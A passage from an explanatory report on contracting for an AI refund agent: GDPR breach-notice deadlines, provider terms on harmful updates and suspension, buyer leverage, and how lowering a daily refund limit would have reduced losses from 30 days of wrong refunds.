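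When a breach involves personal data, the GDPR already requires a processor to tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the authority. A 24-hour deadline in the vendor's contract specifies what "without undue delay" means.

Under OpenAI's terms, a customer has five business days after notice of a harmful update to decide whether to leave, but the retailer's shadow run takes two weeks. Under the 2025 edition, ending the contract can make the unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment due immediately, unless the customer ends it for cause. The contract should specify whether leaving after a harmful update counts as cause. Anthropic may suspend access for several reasons, including a material rise in the cost of providing the service, and accepts no liability for the consequences. On those terms, an agent vendor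 can't safely promise the retailer uninterrupted service without a second provider.

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence of which clauses buyers obtain. The law firm Clifford Chance thinks a company can push for better warranties, wider indemnities and higher liability caps if it pays substantial sums or has a valuable relationship with the supplier, but may not have that option with an off-the-shelf tool. The firm expects suppliers to offer more as adoption grows, as they did when software first moved to subscriptions.

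Published terms show some signs of change. Linear, which sells project management software, has added terms for AI coding sessions. Its *Terms of Service Changes* (2026) announced an indemnity for intellectual property claims and extended the liability caps, which had protected only Linear, to its customers. The extended caps limit what a customer could owe Linear, but neither change would help with a wrong refund.

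With $300,000 a year to spend, the retailer could probably get some of these clauses from a small agent vendor and few from a large model provider. It should ask first for logs and incident notice, since it can't meet its own legal duties without them. If the vendor won't raise the cap, the retailer can still reduce the loss by lowering its daily refund limit. A limit of $11,000 instead of $15,000 would have cut the 30 days of wrong refunds from $180,000 to $60,000, although staff would have had to review refunds on more of the busy days.
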